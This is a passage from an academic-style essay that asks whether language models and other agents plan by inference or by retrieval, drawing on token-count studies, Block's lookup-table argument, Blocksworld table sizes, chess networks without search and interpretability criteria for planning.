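Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. Harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two, took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people on sums written in numerals but not on sums written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed a similar difference. A general habit of wordiness doesn't explain these results well. The effort setting barely changed how many tokens the models used for arithmetic, so the experiment can't show what more thinking would have done. Hu and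 Wang conclude that the models learned in training how much to write for each kind of problem.

Question length may explain some of the match between models and people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested inference to the best explanation, found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human response time. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still correlated with human response times after controlling for length.

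But even if a model's thinking times matched people's perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model infers. Researchers haven't settled from response times whether adults count or remember the answer even in simple addition, so a model that matched those times could be doing either.

### Varying difficulty and familiarity separately

Most of these studies changed only one thing, or changed two together. Renaming makes a task less familiar without making its logic harder. A larger puzzle is harder, but the model has probably also seen fewer examples of it. A sound test has to vary difficulty while familiarity stays fixed, and familiarity while difficulty stays fixed. These invented token counts show why it needs both:

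| How the model finds its plan | Familiar, easy | Familiar, hard | Unfamiliar, easy | Unfamiliar, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out every plan | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Recalls familiar plans and works out the rest | 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Only recalls, but more slowly when the task is unfamiliar | 300 | 300 | 900 | 900 |

All three models use more tokens on unfamiliar tasks, so the increase Corrêa and colleagues found fits any of them. If every task were unfamiliar, the first two models would look identical. An experimenter can tell all three apart only by comparing how difficulty affects token use on familiar tasks and on unfamiliar ones.

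To vary difficulty alone, the experimenter could write pairs of tasks with equally long descriptions and equally long plans. In one Sokoban level, the obvious route for the first box would work. In its partner, that route would trap another box, so the solver would have to find a different route of the same length. A classical planner could confirm that the second level takes more search. The experimenter should not use language models' success rates to measure difficulty, because those also depend on how familiar the models are with the task.

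Researchers could vary familiarity alone by generating two sets of rules that are equally hard for a planner, training one copy of an open-weight model on each set, and testing both copies on both sets. Switching people to new letters in alphabet arithmetic is the same precaution. With a commercial model, researchers would have to rely on renaming, preferably with short, harmless words that take no more tokens than the originals.

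Palod and colleagues come closest to this design, because they measured how token counts changed with difficulty on familiar and unfamiliar mazes. The counts rose with difficulty on familiar mazes but not on some unfamiliar ones, which fits none of the rows in the table. This might happen if the model had learned to produce text that looks like a search. Separate counts for solved and unsolved mazes would have made this clearer.

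A model might also have learned to write more whenever a problem looks hard, whether or not the extra tokens help. To find out whether they do, an experimenter has to control the amount of reasoning, as Guez and colleagues did with their idle steps. If the model needs the tokens to work out its plan, stopping it after 500 tokens should hurt its performance much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The experimenter could also have the model write the same number of tokens of irrelevant text before it answers. If it did just as well with that text, it wasn't using the written steps to find its plan.

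## A complete lookup table and a chess network without search

Tests with idle steps, irrelevant text or paired tasks can each expose some kinds of retrieval, but none would expose an agent that had stored a response, and the right delay before it, for every situation an experimenter could create. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine for conversation, and his argument applies just as well to planning.

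### A reply for every conversation

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. His counterexample works like this:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
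2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. They might base that side on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the second sentence. After the judge's next message, it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and types the next sentence from one of those.

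The machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his own ability from these games. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

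Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behavior shows this, not its inner workings.

### From conversations to plans

In the planning version, observations replace the judge's messages and actions replace the replies. Suppose a test lasts at most 1,000 turns, and on each turn the agent sees one of a finite number of scenes and chooses one of a finite number of actions. Before the test, a planner goes through every possible history of what the agent has seen and done, and writes down a good next action for each. During the test, the agent only looks up its history so far and takes the action listed.

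This agent would pass all the kinds of test discussed so far:

- Changed goals. The history in which pellets have made a rat ill has its own entry, which is not to press the lever.
- Changed preconditions. "Wash my car" and "buy a gift card at the car wash" lead to different entries.
- New names. A task written in random strings is one more input with its own entry.
- Unstated rules. If a striped tile has just closed a gate, the entry for that history avoids striped tiles.
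- Thinking time. The entries for harder tasks include longer delays.

The planner did all the means-end inference before the test, when it compiled the table. The agent never considers what an action requires or changes. So no behavioral test of limited length can prove that an agent infers, if proof means excluding every logical possibility.

The likelihood ratio between an inferring agent and the table is therefore always 1. But an observer who has good reason to think no such table exists can give the table hypothesis a prior probability near zero.

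### Why nobody could build the table

Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too big. He estimated that an hour-long conversation has about 100 sentences, each of which could be any of 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence *is*. That is a fair reply to a definition, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how a particular crow or language model found its plan.

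Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses addition, a simpler skill, to explain why size matters. He imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. One book in the room gives the sum of every possible list. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Another book is a pamphlet with a small table for adding two digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorized the pamphlet would really know how to add, even if they had never heard of addition.

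Whether someone using a stored table is adding depends on the task, not on the size of the table. A third book relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which is 10²⁰ entries and about the limit of what anyone could build when Levesque was writing. In Levesque's view, someone who used it to work through a list of twenty numbers would still be adding, but in a very large base. If the task were to add only two ten-digit numbers, the same person could look up the answer without knowing how to add. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of a skill only when the possible questions far outnumber the answers anyone could store.

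Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation has to be to reach that point. Every additional bit of conversation doubles the number of entries the machine needs, so a machine with *S* bits of storage can handle only about log₂ *S* bits. Shieber put the capacity of the whole universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which gives:

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

English carries about one bit per character, so this limit is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

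In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounted for the time the machine needs to fetch each reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the machine can't use storage that is too far away to reach in time, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, would last less than six seconds.

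Block suggested that infinitely divisible matter might store unlimited information in a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that a region's surface area physically limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

An experimenter can exploit this by testing a random sample of inputs. Suppose an agent can solve at most half the tasks in a large set. If the experimenter draws 100 tasks at random, the chance that the agent solves 75 or more is below e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500, by the bound Shieber uses. With 1,000 tasks and 750 successes, it is below 1 in 10²⁷. The tasks must be drawn at random, because a table containing only the test's own tasks would be small. The program that replays recorded moves in the public ARC-AGI-3 games is such a table.

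### Counting stacks of blocks

For Blocksworld, we can work out exactly how large the table would have to be. The number of ways to arrange *n* different blocks on a table is:

Σ C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *n*!/*k*!, for *k* from 1 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of towers. There are *n*! ways to put the blocks in a row, and C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) ways to cut the row into *k* towers, since the cuts go in *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 gaps between blocks. It doesn't matter where on the table each tower stands, so the formula divides by *k*!, the number of ways to order the towers. Three blocks give 6 arrangements with one tower, 6 with two and 1 with three, or 13 in total.

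A task consists of a start and a goal. If the goal specifies where every block should be, the number of tasks is the square of the number of arrangements. The table needs one entry per task, giving the next move. After that move, the agent looks up the new arrangement with the same goal.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal | Entries after renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 169 | 39 |
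| 5 | 501 | 251,001 | 3,507 |
| 8 | 394,353 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 8.7 million |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 billion |
| 12 | 12,470,162,233 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | 2.1 × 10²³ |

The language model DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of memory, or a little more than 10¹² bytes, according to Corrêa and colleagues. At one byte per entry, the plain table for five blocks takes up about as much space as a small photograph, so PlanBench's tasks can't rule out a table. The table for eight blocks would also fit in DeepSeek-R1's memory, but the table for nine blocks would be about 20 times too large, and the table for ten blocks over 3,000 times too large.

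The last column shows how much renumbering the blocks can shrink the table. Before looking anything up, the agent numbers the blocks by their starting positions, beginning with the tallest tower and counting from the bottom up. Two starts whose towers have the same heights then look identical, and only the goals differ. Ten blocks can form towers in just 42 combinations of heights, so the table needs 42 × 58,941,091 entries, or about 2.5 billion, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. With renumbering, a table for 12 blocks would still fit in DeepSeek-R1's memory, but one for 13 would not.

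Block expected such savings. He wrote that tricks might shrink his machine without making it any smarter, but would only postpone the explosion. Renumbering, for example, makes room in the table for four more blocks, but it doesn't help with Corrêa's largest tasks, which have 477 blocks. The number of arrangements of 477 blocks has more than 1,000 digits.

### A small rule can replace the table

Ruling out the large book in Levesque's example leaves only procedures that we would call addition. But in Blocksworld, the unstack-and-rebuild rule remains after the table is ruled out. It takes only a few lines to write down, and few people would call it means-end inference.

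A slightly better version leaves a block alone if it and everything below it are already in their final places. Every other block has to move at least once in any plan, and the rule moves it at most twice, once to the table and once to its place in the goal. Its plans are therefore never more than twice as long as the shortest possible. Slaney and Thiebaux studied methods with this guarantee in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*. Their programs could handle ten thousand blocks in a second, and on average the plans were much closer to the shortest length than the guarantee requires.

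Finding the shortest plan is much harder. *Blocks World*, by Slaney and Thiébaux, describes a program that does this for up to about 150 blocks. An experimenter could therefore make the simple rule fail by asking for the shortest plan. If A is on B, C is beside them and the goal is A on C, one move is enough, but an agent that first puts every block on the table needs two. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their tests didn't penalize Gemini 3.1 Pro for the extra moves when it used the rule.

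The rule would also fail if the table could hold only three blocks or a clamp held one block down. But a few extra lines could fix each problem, and the policy would still be small. Adding more blocks therefore can't distinguish inference from a good rule, although it quickly rules out a lookup table.

### What it costs to adapt an old plan

An agent between a complete table and a single rule stores a moderate number of plans and patches the nearest one. It seems to need less storage than the table, but in *Plan reuse versus plan generation* (1995), Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved that in the worst case, patching an old plan takes no less computation than making a new one.

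A made-up example shows why. A difficult stacking task has an added master button that completes the goal at once if the power is on. While the power is on, the agent stores the plan of pressing the button. If the power then goes off, only one fact has changed, but the stored plan is useless and the agent has to solve the original task from scratch. Such a button can be added to any planning task, so a method that could always adapt a plan quickly after a small change could also solve every planning task quickly.

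Nebel and Koehler showed that keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be strictly harder than making a new one, since the agent also has to work out which steps it can keep. Finding a suitable plan in the store can also be slow. If the stored task and the new one both have ten blocks, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to match the old blocks to the new ones.

This matters for the patching agent that solved the clamp task 70 percent of the time in the first illustration. If it could repair its plans after *any* change, its repairs would involve as much work as planning, and we would have little reason to call them retrieval. But these are worst cases, and most everyday changes are much easier to handle. A good draft can also save effort, as GPT-4's drafts did for the planner LPG. Patching is therefore a plausible rival explanation when a test makes mild changes, and less plausible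 when the changes disrupt most of the plan.

### Chess without search

Chess is a much harder test of what a policy can do. It has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions by common estimates, far too many for a table, and there is no known rule for playing it well that is as simple as unstacking and rebuilding. For decades, strong chess programs relied on searching through millions of continuations.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network to play without searching through future moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them about 15 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position alone. It plays by rating every legal move and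 choosing the highest-rated one.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and that people tend to resign lost positions instead of making it finish the game.

In terms of the park example, each rating is a cached value. The network compares moves, but the procedure around it never plays out what would follow. Block's point about Jones applies in part, because Stockfish did the searching during training and some of the quality of the play comes from it. But Jones always had a grandmaster's move to copy, whereas the network often has to rate moves in positions Stockfish never evaluated for it. The network has learned something more general than a store of Stockfish's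 answers.

The network also has a weakness that we would expect from cached values. When it is winning easily, many moves have a predicted chance of winning of almost 100 percent, so it may keep choosing among them without ever delivering checkmate. A player with a plan for checkmate would have a reason to prefer the plan's next step. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish help the network choose in such positions.

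*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a network of the same size on positions very different from those in its training. The network still consistently chose legal moves and often found good ones in unusual puzzles. It also played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, making memorized openings useless. It adapted to some extent but played worse than programs that search. It was at less of a disadvantage against people on Lichess.

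These results rule out a memory for particular positions but are consistent with a flexible policy. Chess960 changes the starting layout and castling but not how the pieces move or capture, so it tests a new layout more than new dynamics. A stronger test would change how one piece moves and tell the player the new rule. An engine with the rule in its action model could search as usual. The network has no way to receive the rule, so it would have to learn new values from many more games.

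### Looking ahead inside a network

A network that runs without a search program might still have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that normally combines the network with search. They switched the search off and used puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't.

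In one experiment, the researchers changed a puzzle slightly so that the best move no longer worked, then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the changed puzzle into the original. For most squares this made little difference. But if the square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, the network often gave the right first move a much lower probability. The researchers also trained a probe that could read the second move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy, in positions where the network rated a single line best.

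Leela's choice therefore depends on a move it hasn't made yet. A simple reaction to the position wouldn't explain this, but a remembered combination might. Someone who knows the standard combination of sacrificing the queen and then giving checkmate with the knight has the second move in mind when she makes the first. Weighing several lines against one another would be stronger evidence of means-end inference. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of this in the same network, along with information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how far it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

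Ruoss's network may work differently, since it has a different design and learned from different data, and two networks can compute the same moves in different ways.

### Criteria for planning in language models

The same can happen when language models write verse. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose criteria for deciding when a model plans a later word and when it improvises. They use a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable word or idea. A model is planning a later word if one feature, active at an earlier point, meets two conditions:

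- Future-token encoding. The later word is among the words that the feature most strongly promotes.
- Precursor influence. When the researchers suppress the feature at that earlier point and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears.

If suppressing the feature has an effect only right before the model writes the word, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if the word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

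In the first test, a model had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, and that suppressing this representation made it write a different line, ending in "habit". Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, also produced a rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. A reader couldn't tell from these lines that only Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its ending.

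Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma solved correctly. Gemma planned in some and improvised in others, and sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. One task was to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. Gemma used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature that promoted the "2" made Gemma abandon the formula and write a different program, which failed.

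The model planned the "2" by these criteria, but it may have recalled the formula rather than worked it out. The formula is in many textbooks, and a model that recalled it would also represent the "2" before writing the first bracket. The criteria distinguish planning ahead from improvising, but not inference from retrieval.

There is also some doubt about this example. The earliest feature that met both conditions was active in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The model had probably not yet processed what it had to find, so the feature can hardly have represented a plan. Suppressing it may instead have disrupted how the model processed the task.

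To get evidence of inference, researchers would have to find a representation of what the actions do and show that changing it changes the plan to match. The Sokoban network came closer to this, since its connections encoded the effects of a push. In a language model that has just read that a clamp holds block B, researchers could try to reverse only the internal representation of that fact. If the model then left out the step that releases the clamp but could still describe how clamps work, it must have been using the fact to build its plan.

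### Is good behavior within limits enough?

Some researchers think none of this is necessary and that behavior is enough if we account for limited resources. Shieber proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Such an agent can't have memorized its replies. Levesque similarly concludes that "Turing is right: the behaviour is the real issue", because simple tricks don't scale up to behavior this complex.

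Block objected in advance that a limit on storage or search is already a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds one has accepted his main point. He also argued that if the limit bans all methods that need exponentially more storage or computation as problems grow, it may exclude people, whose own methods may just be good enough for problems of ordinary size. If it bans only methods that come to need too much within the length of the test, some version of his machine may pass.

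Shieber answers the first point by arguing that a judge can check the condition from outside. A complete table for tests of a minute or more would have to be larger than the universe, so a machine that passes many randomly chosen tests of that length isn't relying on one. This is a good answer, and it also rules out the planning version of the table. But Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and accepts that another objection to the Turing test might succeed.

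Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a reply to the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Some of Searle's critics accept this for a giant lookup table, but say we could explain how a *small* program passes only by supposing that it has abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting because it implies that two programs with identical behavior could differ in whether they have minds just because one is exponentially larger, but he is reluctant to endorse it.

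Doing well on planning tests within one domain doesn't show that a small system reasons. The unstacking rule is tiny, and the chess network's 270 million parameters would fit on a phone, yet both can do well without comparing possible futures. The same is true of the simulated habits that produced planning-like behavior in the two-step task.

The view is more convincing when the rules vary. If an experimenter randomly draws the preconditions and effects of every action from a huge range and describes them to the agent, no agent can store a policy for every set of rules. The agent has to produce a plan from the description. Levesque would presumably say that any method that does this for arbitrary rules is means-end inference, just as any method for summing arbitrary lists is addition.

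But addition is easy enough that one short method always works. No known method solves every planning task in a reasonable time, so even the best agent succeeds only on some of them, and a shortcut may be enough for those. An experimenter who finds that an agent solves 80 percent of randomly generated tasks would still need to know how many of them a good shortcut could solve.

Knowing how a system works can also help predict where it will fail. Someone who knew that Ruoss's network stores only the chance of winning could have predicted, before seeing it play, that it might drift in positions it had already won. A long enough behavioral test would also have revealed the drifting, but the tester would have had to let the games continue past the point where most human opponents resigned.
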